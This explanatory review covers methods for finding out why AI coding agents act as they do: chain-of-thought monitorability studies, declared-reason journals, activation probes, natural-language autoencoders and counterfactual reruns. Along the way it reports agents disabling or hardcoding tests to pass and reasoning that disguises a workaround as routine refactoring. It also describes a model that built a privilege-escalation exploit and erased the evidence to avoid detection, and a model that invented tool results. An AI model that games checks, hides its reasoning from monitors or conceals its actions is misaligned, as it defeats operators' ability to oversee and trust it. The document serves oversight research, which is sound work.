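Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that the hint test is too strict because it treats an incomplete account as an unfaithful one. A model's computation is spread over a very large number of values, so any short text about it has to leave things out. On questions that take several steps of reasoning, many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures, including more than half of them in some models.

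An operator may not need a complete account of why the model acted. Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can predict a particular property of what the model did, such as whether it cheated. Reasoning that omits a cause can score badly on faithfulness but still score well on monitorability if it reveals what the model did.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by about 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and research groups, gives the main argument for expecting written reasoning to reveal the cause of an action. Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, which passes information upward through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a token. Information from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only as a written token. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, must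 therefore pass through the text. Models also learn from human writing, so people can usually read this text.

Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud and distinguish it from a propensity to do so. On an easy task, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, and a change in training could remove that tendency. They also acknowledge that some relevant reasoning may never appear in the text even when the task is hard, and that some harmful actions may need little reasoning.

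METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested the idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It replaced the multiple-choice questions with maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, which makes guessing impractical, and kept problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts. It then added one of 131 clues. Some gave the answer outright, while others were small puzzles, such as an email exchange in which the reader has to solve a brainteaser and add four. If the model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

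METR also measured how well each model could decode each clue without writing anything. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, it found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the decoding steps nor mentioned a clue. A second model read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that hadn't. It also detected about 99% of the runs that used clues easy enough to use without written reasoning.

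Those rates would still produce many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, the detector would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 of the rest, so only about one alarm in five would be correct. The experiment used a rather unnatural prompt that pushed the models to use the clues, because without it Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored them. All three models date from 2025 or earlier.

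Reasoning can also meet METR's standard while misstating where its steps came from, as long as it shows every major step. In one of METR's invented examples, the model claims to have learned in a dream which numbers to multiply, and the text meets the standard because it shows the arithmetic. That could be enough for a monitor looking for misuse of a clue, but an operator who wants to know whether an instruction file led the agent to disable a check needs an accurate account of the source, which the standard doesn't require.

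### Hard tasks with easily added influences

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a gap in the argument from necessity. A model may need written reasoning to do a task but not to let a particular factor influence its answer. In their illustration, a model has to convert laboratory values step by step before it can diagnose a patient, but it can take the patient's age into account in a single pass through its layers, without written reasoning.

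To look for such cases, they ran hard diagnosis and prediction tasks with and without a given attribute. Let p₁ be the probability that the model gives a certain answer when the attribute is present, and p₀ the probability when it is absent. Then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of those answers on which the attribute must have had an influence. If the answer appears in 50% of runs with the attribute and 40% without it, R is 0.2, and good reasoning should mention the influence in at least a fifth of the answers. If it does so in only 2%, the monitorability score is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1, where 1 is the best possible. To rule out an answer that the model had settled on before it began to write, they counted only cases in which the model gave that answer less than 1% of the time without reasoning.

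On a difficult medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues found failures of this kind in four open-weight models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families. A patient's sex can be a good reason for a diagnosis, so the result doesn't show models concealing misconduct. The score also assumes that a fair explanation would mention an influence of this size. R describes a set of runs, so it can't be used to identify which individual answers depended on the attribute.

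This fits METR's result. METR's harder clues were themselves puzzles, so the model had to write about what the monitor was looking for. Bürger and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning becomes monitorable when the influence itself takes enough consecutive steps to work out.

Commenting out a failing check is more like being influenced by the patient's sex than like solving the brainteaser. An agent may need pages of reasoning to find out why the discount test fails, and the text will probably show that work well. But the choice between repairing the code and disabling the check could depend on a general tendency to get tests to pass, which requires no reasoning.

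### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

A model that does the same work with less text also leaves less to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests, in which a second model read Astra's reasoning, its actions or both, and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer or whether it had cheated on a coding task.

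OpenAI scores the answers with a measure called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags every run catches all the misconduct but clears no honest run, so it scores 0. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962 = 0.96.

Monitors did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, whether they read only the reasoning or everything. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter and less informative reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in a few settings. In one of them, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion. Bürger and colleagues describe the same pattern.

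The wording of the reasoning also mattered in coding tasks. Sol's reasoning more explicitly described a workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra's often described it as ordinary modularization, or splitting code into separate parts. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate and attributes much of the difference to the monitor's cutoff. In the discount example, the equivalent might be "Tidy up the test file before the final run", which an operator could read without learning that a check had been removed.

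Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and final outputs did better than they had with Sol. The gain was partly real, because Astra's answers mentioned the planted influence more often, but it also partly reflected errors the monitor had made on Sol. OpenAI also reports that when tests deliberately pushed the model to evade its monitors, the reasoning could be unreliable evidence of what the model was doing. It says that Astra respects security and safety restrictions better than Sol overall. Both findings come from OpenAI's own tests. Outside users receive at most summaries of the reasoning, so they cannot repeat the tests that depend on the full text.

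### Reasons declared with an action

Most of the experiments so far concern text that a model writes before it acts or answers. An operator may also have a reason the agent stated along with the action, or its answer to a question asked afterwards. These three kinds of text can describe the discount check in almost the same words and still differ as evidence of what caused the action.

| Statement | Example | Could the text have affected the edit? |
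|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, before the tool call | "The changelog retired the discount, so this check is out of date." | Yes |
| Reason declared in the tool call | "Disable an obsolete check so that the suite can pass." | Only if the model writes the reason before the command |
| Answer to "Why did you do that?" | "I disabled it because you no longer offer that discount." | No |

EPISTEME, a harness built by Bobadilla and colleagues, requires the agent to declare a type and a reason for every shell command. The types include collecting information, testing a hypothesis and making a lasting change, and the reason must have at least 20 characters. The harness records each declaration and the command's observed effects in a journal that the agent cannot edit. If the agent declares a command read-only but the command changes a file, that counts as a contradiction. In a stricter mode, the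 harness refuses to run a command declared read-only if its text contains an obvious editing operation.

If the agent disables the discount check with a shell command and declares the command an experiment, the changed test file proves the declared type false. If the agent uses the harness's file-editing tool instead, it declares no type that could be checked, because the harness assigns a type to those edits itself. The operator would then have only the stated reason and, if the tests are on a list of protected files, a flag that one of them had changed.

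In the tests on ImpossibleBench, the journal exposed 44 of the 49 cheating runs, or 90% (95% confidence interval 78% to 96%). It exposed 14 of 18 for Qwen3-235B and 30 of 31 for Mistral Large 3. In one stated reason, an agent described inserting "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". The comparison with the files exposed no cheating runs beyond those disclosed in the stated reasons. It couldn't have caught any of the runs that tailored code to the faulty test, because the agents made all those changes with the file tools. The result therefore depends on the two models having described their cheating plainly.

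An operator shouldn't expect to catch 90% of cheating this way. Before the raters read the reasons, Bobadilla and colleagues had already used mechanical rules to identify the runs that cheated and had located the calls that did it. An operator would have to find such calls among thousands (the 400 runs contained almost 7,000). The experiment also had no comparison group of agents that didn't have to give reasons, so it can't show how much of the cheating an ordinary transcript would have revealed, or whether requiring reasons changed how often the agents cheated.

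The journal is better evidence of misconduct than of motive. The agent gave its purpose as "To pass the unit tests", but the task had asked for that, so an honest agent could give the same purpose for a proper repair. The agent also wrote its reason before the command ran, but the model may already have chosen the command by then. For the discount check, "Disable an obsolete check so that the suite can pass" combines two of the three possible explanations, so we can't tell which one mattered.

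Evidence that an agent knew it was breaking the rules would narrow the possible explanations for its action. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) attributes the reward hacking it studied, in which AI systems cheated, to misalignment, because the systems knew users didn't want the behaviour and went ahead anyway. Such knowledge would make it less likely that the agent honestly believed the discount check was obsolete. The edit could still have come from a general tendency to get tests to pass or from an instruction file.

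### Asking the agent afterwards

The easiest method is to ask the agent why it did something, such as editing a file. The question starts another round of the loop, in which the model receives the transcript, now including the edit, and writes a reply. It can draw on any earlier reasoning still in the context, but it has no separate record of why it made the edit. If the harness has trimmed the history, the model has less information when it replies than it had when it made the edit. If the harness has switched to a backup model, the explanation comes from a different model than the one that made the edit.

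Xu and colleagues questioned agents about their work in copies of the agents' sessions. The answers scored 93.6%, but the questions were about facts in the record. The record cannot confirm an answer about what caused a decision.

One of the planted hints comes close to testing such answers. Researchers write an answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, then ask the model to explain its reasoning and not to anchor on the earlier response. The models Young tested acknowledged this hint in only 35.5% of the cases where it changed their answer, the lowest rate of the six hints. A model can evidently argue for an answer it never chose without mentioning that the answer was already in the conversation. An operator who asks about a finished edit creates a similar situation, since the edit is already there and the model only has to make sense of it.

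The wording of the question can also influence the answer. "Did the instruction file tell you to do that?" contains a suggestion, and in the hint experiments models often adopted a user's suggestion without acknowledging it. An open question avoids this, though the reply may still be just a plausible story. The answer is also limited because the model cannot observe the random draws that affect its actions. If the agent disables the check in 30% of identical runs, a random draw is part of the reason it did so this time.

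Some developers have trained models to predict their own behaviour, which might make such answers more accurate. Without evidence that it has done so for the model in question, the operator can treat the answer as a prediction to test. If the agent says that the discount was obsolete, the operator can take a fresh copy of the project, add a current specification that confirms the discount, and run the task several times to see whether the agent now repairs the pricing code.

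## Reading a model's internal activations to explain its actions

An agent's written reasons can leave out what caused an action, but the model's activations are part of the computation that produced the action. For each token, every layer produces an activation, which is a list of numbers that later layers use. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, each list has 3,584 numbers. People can't read these lists directly, so researchers use activation-reading tools to turn them into something like a score or a sentence.

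A pattern in a model's activations may predict an action without having anything to do with its cause. To test whether it is a cause, researchers have to change the activations while the model runs and check whether the action changes too.

### Four tools

A linear probe estimates the probability that a label applies. To build one that predicts test edits, researchers record activations from many steps and label each step 1 if the agent went on to edit a test file and 0 if it didn't. They then fit a weight to each number in the activation. The probe's output is

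p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training chooses w and b to minimise the loss

L = −(1/K) Σₖ [yₖ log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ)]

over K labelled steps, where yₖ is the label of step k. The loss is high when the probe is confident and wrong. If w · h + b comes to 1.5 just before the agent disables the discount check, the probe outputs 0.82.

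A probe can predict an action accurately by detecting something that merely accompanies it. For example, if agents often edit tests after a prompt that mentions tests, a probe could succeed by detecting the mention. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) uses probes to predict when an agent will need information from earlier in a run. To address this problem, it compares the activations with what the visible text alone would predict, and it presents its results as predictive rather than causal.

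A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites an activation as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary that it learns in training:

z = φ(W₁h + b₁)  and  ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here z lists how strongly each feature is active, φ is a function that sets many of the entries to zero, and ĥ is the activation rebuilt from the features. In a common version, training minimises

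‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activation accurately while paying a penalty, set by λ, for using many features. The features have no names at first. A person or a model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that such a label may describe something that only correlates with what the feature does.

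An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations. Researchers put activations into its prompt in place of some of the words, ask a question whose answer they know, and train the oracle to give that answer. An operator could then ask the oracle an open-ended question, such as why a coding agent is about to edit a file. The oracle may give a fluent answer even if the activations don't contain the information.

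A natural-language autoencoder, or NLA, translates an activation into text and back. Anthropic introduced the method in 2026. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation h where a word would normally go and writes a description of four or five short fragments. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces ĥ, an estimate of the original activation. Researchers train the two together to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

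Nothing in this error requires readable English. To get it, Anthropic first trained the verbalizer on summaries, written by Claude, of the text that came before each activation, and then penalised it for drifting from that style. Researchers measure the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time. Šekrst and Geld give scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for the NLAs of three Claude models.

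For the edit that disables the discount check, the four tools might produce these invented outputs:

| Tool | Output |
|---|---|
| Linear probe for test edits | 0.82 |
| Sparse autoencoder | "test files" 6.1; "commented-out code" 4.3; "outdated information" 1.2 |
| Activation oracle, asked for the reason | "The model thinks the check is out of date." |
| Natural-language autoencoder | "Failing discount test; about to comment out a line; wants the suite to pass" |

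The oracle and the NLA give different reasons here, and an operator couldn't tell from the outputs which one is right.

### Is a tool needed, and will the model call one?

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) tried to predict before each action whether the task needed a tool and how risky the next tool call would be. They used OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B on recorded runs from an NVIDIA dataset. They averaged the activations of the last 32 tokens before an action, passed them through sparse autoencoders at several layers, and trained linear probes on the resulting features.

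For each step, one probe gives the probability that a tool is needed, and the other gives the probabilities of low, medium and high risk. In a run about company finances, the probes gave a request for Tesla's income statement a 0.881 probability of needing a tool and a 0.997 probability of low risk. On the follow-up turn, the probability that a tool was needed fell to 0.202.

| Accuracy | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
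|---|---|---|
| Need, from autoencoder features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Need, from raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Risk, from autoencoder features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk, from raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| Risk, if the answer is always "low" | about 89% | about 87% |

About half of the steps needed a tool, so guessing would be right about half the time, and the probes that predicted tool need did much better than that. The risk probes look weaker when compared with a rule that always answers "low", although the feature-based ones caught 49 of 69 high-risk calls on GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 on Gemma. Probes on raw activations were consistently more accurate than those on features. Tatsat and Shater prefer the features because an auditor can see which features led to a warning.

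The risk labels would help the operator of a coding agent very little. They depend on keywords in the tool's name, so reading data counts as low risk, writing a file as medium and running a shell command as high. An ordinary test run would get the same label as a recursive delete. Disabling the discount check would be labelled medium risk if the agent used a file editor and high risk if it used the shell.

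The labels for whether a step needs a tool come from the next action in the recorded run, which may differ from what the monitored model does. This difference can be useful because a log doesn't record a tool call that the model failed to make. When GPT-OSS worked through the runs itself, it failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe warned of about three quarters of these failures. In the main test, the probe raised a false alarm in 23% of the steps that needed no tool.

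Tatsat and Shater then set the ten most important features to zero, which reversed the GPT-OSS probe's answer in 4 of 10 steps. They changed only the probe's input, so the experiment shows which features the probe relies on, but not whether the model relies on them too. Some of the most important features had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which suggests that the probe partly detects topics in which tool use is common.

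A model's activations may also indicate that it needs a tool even when it doesn't call one. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight models arithmetic problems with a calculator and factual questions with a search tool. They counted a tool as needed if the model failed the question at least once in ten attempts without it. By this standard, the models made the wrong choice about calling a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

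The researchers trained one probe to detect whether a call was needed and another to detect whether the model was about to make one, then compared the probes' weights. The two sets of weights were almost unrelated (cosine similarity near 0) in the late layers at the last token before the reply, where the model selects its next token. In most of the wrong choices they traced, the first probe correctly detected whether a call was needed, but the model did the opposite.

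Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing, though "knowing" may be too strong. Longer arithmetic expressions tend to be harder, so the probe may be detecting length, which a model can represent without using it to judge its own ability. Either way, a reading of "tool needed" poorly predicts a tool call. When the researchers used the need probe to force or block calls, wrong choices by Qwen3-8B on arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. This shows that the reading is useful, but not that the model normally acts on it, because the intervention overrode the model's output.

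### A direction that starts and stops tool calls

The best causal evidence about tool decisions comes from *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), in which Gong, Han and colleagues changed the model's activations directly. They wrote 500 pairs of coding prompts that differed in a single verb. For example, Qwen3-8B opened a tool call when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept only pairs that showed this contrast.

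From 300 of the pairs, they computed the average difference between the two activations at layer 24, at the last token of the prompt:

μ = mean of [h(action verb) − h(discussion verb)]

They then added μ to the activation on prompts that normally produced text, and subtracted it on prompts that normally produced a call.

| Setting | Text replies that became calls when they added μ | Calls that stopped when they subtracted μ |
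|---|---|---|
| The other 200 coding pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database and email requests | 100% | 100% |
| Long customer-support conversations | 70.0% | 36.7% |

For the web, database and email requests, the researchers kept the direction of μ but adjusted its length. The support conversations had 16 to 43 available tools and thousands of tokens of history. There, a random vector of the same length stopped 1.5% of calls and started none, so the effect of μ doesn't come just from disturbing the model. The researchers found similar directions in seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, though the effects were weaker in Granite.

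Gong and colleagues also found that the harness's template showing the format of a tool call made calling a tool Qwen3-8B's default, and that verbs such as "discuss" suppressed it. With the harness's full instructions, the model opened a tool call with an average probability of 0.85 when the request was neutral and 0.004 when it was to discuss or analyse. Without the template, the probability fell almost to zero even for neutral requests. If an agent acts when its operator wanted only an answer, the harness's instructions may be part of the cause.

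The direction controls whether the model opens a tool call, but the researchers did not test whether the call was the right one. A coding agent calls a tool at nearly every step, so operators more often want to know why it chose a particular call. The direction couldn't distinguish an agent about to repair the pricing code from one about to disable the check. The main experiments also ran the model without a chain of thought, whereas many coding agents reason at length before they act.

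### Signs of failure during a run

*From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) tracks a model's activations over the course of a run to try to find the step at which a failed run goes wrong. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, to do household chores in ALFWorld and school science experiments in ScienceWorld, both text simulations. In one failed run, the agent began a sensible search for a roll of paper, then tried to use a drawer that didn't exist.

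To score step t, they let the agent continue from that step N times and averaged the final rewards:

rₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ

Conformal prediction compared each step's score with scores from known successful and failing steps, and labelled the step only when it clearly belonged to one group. This kept each kind of labelling error below 10%. A separate linear probe was then trained for each step and layer.

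In the reported layers, the probes were 83% to 100% accurate on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld task, 50% to 100% on unfamiliar kinds, and 60% to 95% in ALFWorld. At step 10 of the unfamiliar tasks, accuracy was 50% in one layer and 100% in three others, which suggests that there were very few test cases. The results for later steps are therefore imprecise.

Most of this evidence is correlational. In one preliminary intervention, Kaur and colleagues pushed the activations toward the "success" direction at step 3, which raised accuracy by 1.1%. Methods that use more compute raised it by between 2.8% and 6.8%. A probe of this kind could warn an operator that a run is likely to fail, but it couldn't explain why, because its labels record only how runs tend to end from a given step.

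### How Anthropic uses the readings in audits

Developers can apply these tools to their own closed models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes two audits that Anthropic reported that year. (Mossing works at Anthropic, and Bazzani did the research in its fellowship programme.) In one audit, NLA descriptions led researchers to cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading.

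The other audit concerned an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that had devised an exploit to gain more privileges on a computer system, then removed the evidence. According to the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations, the cleanup was an attempt to avoid detection, and parts of the exploit were deliberately made to look innocuous.

A complete log could show that the model had gained privileges and deleted traces, but not why it deleted them, since a well-behaved agent also removes temporary files when it finishes. The NLA's description suggests concealment, but the verbalizer may have inferred that motive from events that are also visible in the transcript. The verbalizer is well equipped to make such an inference because it began as a copy of the model and learned to write by summarising text.

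Researchers can test a description by editing it. They run the original description d and an edited version d′ through the reconstructor, written AR below, and add the difference to the model's activation:

h′ = h + α [AR(d′) − AR(d)]

where α sets the strength of the change. Šekrst and Geld recount how Anthropic did this in a simple reward-hacking task. The NLA had described even numbers as rewarded. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" and applied the difference, the model's answers changed. In another test, they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and the model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. A similar test of the Mythos case would replace "avoid detection" with "remove temporary files" and check whether the model still deleted the evidence.

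Even a successful test leaves some doubt about what the activation represents. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state in the reward-hacking task affected the answers, but point out that it could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to produce a certain output. The intervention would have the same effect in all three cases.

Anthropic allows for some of this doubt. According to Šekrst and Geld, it looks for themes in the descriptions, avoids relying on single claims, and checks findings with other methods. In one case, a model ignored a rigged tool's result and repeated its earlier answer. The NLA described the model as using a cached answer, and a separate method that traces how internal features contribute to an output supported this description. In another case, descriptions of early Claude Opus 4.6 versions suggested that the model was treating an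 English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which translated prompts were paired with untranslated answers.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

NLA training rewards descriptions that contain enough information to recover an activation. The main objection, from Šekrst and Geld, is that such a description can still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, a car's number plate is enough to find the car in a register but doesn't show how the car works.

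Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a version of this objection on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. He took activations from 40 conversations and treated the NLA's own description of each one as the true account. He then used the reconstructor in place of a human reader. It turned each competing account c back into an activation, and the account that came closest to the real activation won:

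score(c) = cos(AR(c), h)

Some of the competing descriptions described activations from other conversations. Others were fluent copies of the original description with one, two or four false claims. One copy changed only "trademark" to "copyright".

| Competing account | Share of comparisons that the original won |
|---|---|
| Description of another activation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Fluent copy with false claims | 56% to 64% |
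| Copy with one word swapped mechanically | 48% to 51% |

The original description scored better than a copy with a single false claim 60.2% of the time. The 95% interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes 50%, so the result could be due to chance. The descriptions contain plenty of information about which conversation they came from, but the reconstructor barely distinguished correct details from incorrect ones.

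The angles between activations help explain why. A single false claim increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. A light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. A verbalizer could therefore lose more reward in training for unusual phrasing than for a false detail.

This matters for the discount check because the explanations an operator needs to tell apart can be worded almost identically. "Commenting out the check because it is obsolete" and "commenting out the check because it fails" share most of their words, so a good reconstruction would be weak evidence for either one.

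The experiment covered only one NLA and had no human readers. Denamganaï tested only claims that the conversation itself could settle, so the results don't directly measure how well NLAs describe a model's plans or intentions. He also assumed that the original descriptions were true, but NLAs do make false claims, and any mistakes in the originals would have pulled the results toward chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training does little to make details accurate than that most details are false.

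### What better training has changed

Bazzani and Mossing addressed part of this problem. Their baseline NLA for Qwen3-8B used one activation from one layer, while their improved version used activations from 28 layers and a combined signal from earlier tokens. Near the end of training, they also had another model check the descriptions, rewarding verifiably true claims and penalising verifiably false ones. This substantially improved the accuracy of the claims they could check. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged.

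The improved version did better on most of the tests, including some that resemble an auditor's work. One test asked for facts that a model can use but can't easily report, such as a writer's native language or a book's period. Qwen3-8B usually answered more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the text. Operators who have a strong model to read transcripts may not get this advantage, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

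Another test resembles the problem of false work reports. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some of the NLA's descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as fake. If a similar phrase appeared in the description when a coding agent reported "All tests pass", an operator would have good reason to check the log. But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

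Neither the improvements nor training beyond the first 100 rounds raised the NLA's score on the test that comes closest to measuring whether it can explain why a model acted. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a mark beside the correct answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. If the model chose the wrong answer, they removed the mark and ran the question again to see whether the answer changed. A judge then had to work out from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused the error. The activations may hold little information about what the model would do under other conditions. That would fit the CHIVE comparison, in which NLAs and similar tools predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than a reader with only the transcript.

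Longer training made some descriptions less useful. Scores fell on two tests, one about mathematical reasoning and one about the period of a book, even though reconstruction kept improving. This supports the objection that a description can allow accurate reconstruction without being informative.

NLAs sometimes reveal information that is absent from the text. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used models already trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, and compared versions with different secrets on the same text. The descriptions named a version's own secret at 12% to 25% of positions and another version's secret at 2.8% or fewer. A verbalizer that only paraphrased the text would have described all the versions alike, so the result shows that the descriptions can depend on the model's internal state,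 although a secret word is much simpler than a motive.

### Access, cost and where to look

Users of closed models can't apply these tools because they don't have the weights. With an open-weight model, the operator can recompute the activations after a run by feeding the saved transcript back through the same model, if the transcript includes the full context in its original form. Torrielli and colleagues found trained NLAs for only four open-weight models, the largest being Llama-3.3-70B. Operators of other open-weight models would have to train their own NLAs.

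A trained linear probe needs only one multiplication per number in the activation, so an operator can run it at every step. An NLA needs far more compute. The released verbalizers write about 130 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 1.3 million tokens.

An operator can save money by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Bazzani and Mossing found that this helped detect invented results, because the signal was present throughout the invented passage, but made secret words harder to find, because their signal was concentrated at the start of the model's reply. The right length of text to average over depends on what the operator is looking for, which they may not know in advance.

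The alternative is to describe only some positions. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions to learn which positions are worth describing. Their four datasets covered hidden instructions in prompts, dishonest answers and secret words. On three of the datasets, describing only the best 5% of positions kept 95.8% of the success rate achieved by describing every position. Success meant getting a description that mentioned the threat, even if its details were wrong.

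A simple method that used only the structure of the chat, such as who wrote each part, usually chose better positions to read than measurements of the model's computation. It may work less well on coding sessions, because each dataset put the threat in a fixed part of the conversation, whereas a misleading comment can be in any file an agent opens. Torrielli and colleagues cite an earlier study of cheating in agent transcripts that read eight evenly spaced positions. At ordinary positions, the descriptions were mostly about the format of the nearby text. For the discount check, an operator could find the edit in the log and read the activations just before it, but this works only for actions that already look suspicious.

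## Finding causes by changing the input and running the agent again

If an operator suspects that a line in an instruction file made the agent disable the discount check, they can delete the line and run the task again. Agents behave partly at random, so one rerun proves little. A counterfactual test therefore compares how often the agent does something with and without the change.

### The test, step by step

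The operator first turns the behaviour into a yes-or-no question that they can answer from the records of a single run, such as "Did the agent disable, delete or weaken the discount check?" The wording then has to stay fixed, because an operator who changes it after seeing the results can make almost any cause look real.

The operator then deletes the line suspected of being the cause, here "disable broken tests so they don't block the build". Everything else stays the same, including the model, the harness version and the settings, and each run starts from a fresh copy of the project. Alternating runs with and without the line helps in case the vendor changes something halfway through. Deleting the line also shortens the file, so the operator might test a third version that replaces it with an irrelevant line of similar length.

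Suppose the agent disables the check in 18 of 30 runs with the line and in 6 of 30 without it. The difference is

d = p₁ − p₀ = 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40

and its standard error, which measures how much d would vary if the operator repeated the whole test, is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/30 + p₀(1 − p₀)/30] = 0.115

The 95% interval is d ± 1.96 × SE, or roughly 17 to 63 points. The line almost certainly matters, but 60 runs are too few to tell whether it has a modest effect or accounts for nearly all of the behaviour. The agent also disables the check in a fifth of the runs without the line, so something else must sometimes be enough. If the observed rates are taken at face value, the calculation that Bürger and colleagues used implies that the line caused the behaviour in at least two-thirds (0.40/0.60) of the 18 runs where the line was present and the agent disabled the check.

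### Small effects take many runs

A drop from 60% to 20% is large. To detect a fall from 60% to 50%, the operator needs far more runs. The usual formula for the number on each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% and 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. With these rates it gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 runs on each side. If each run takes ten minutes, 770 runs take more than five days one after another. With 30 runs on each side, the same formula gives 80% power only for a fall from 60% to about 26%. A null result from 30 runs is therefore weak evidence that the edited line was harmless.

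Testing many edits raises the risk of a false alarm. If an operator tests 15 edits that do nothing, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is about a 54% chance that at least one will seem to work. The operator can guard against this by repeating any edit that seems to work with new runs and trusting only those results.

### CHIVE

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the whole procedure. Their system, CHIVE, released in August 2026, looks for odd behaviour in a model's ordinary replies and then for its cause:

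1. Sample. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and about 9% come from records that include system prompts or tools.
2. Screen. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes the yes-or-no question that another model uses to count the behaviour from then on.
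3. Investigate. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. Each one edits the prompt, collects a new batch of replies and measures the change in the rate.
4. Verify. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and the researchers discard those with low scores.

In one investigation from the evaluation, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. randomNum(10, 2) can return anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies, giving 9 as the maximum. When the investigator model renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30 replies. Replacing only one name gave an error rate of about 17% or 7%, depending on the name, so the model erred reliably only when both original names were present. Removing the surrounding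 program made no difference, which ruled it out as the cause. An investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigator model.

CHIVE can also reveal when a model's written reasoning gives the wrong cause for its choice. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list. Its chain of thought cited the show's popularity, but when the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies.

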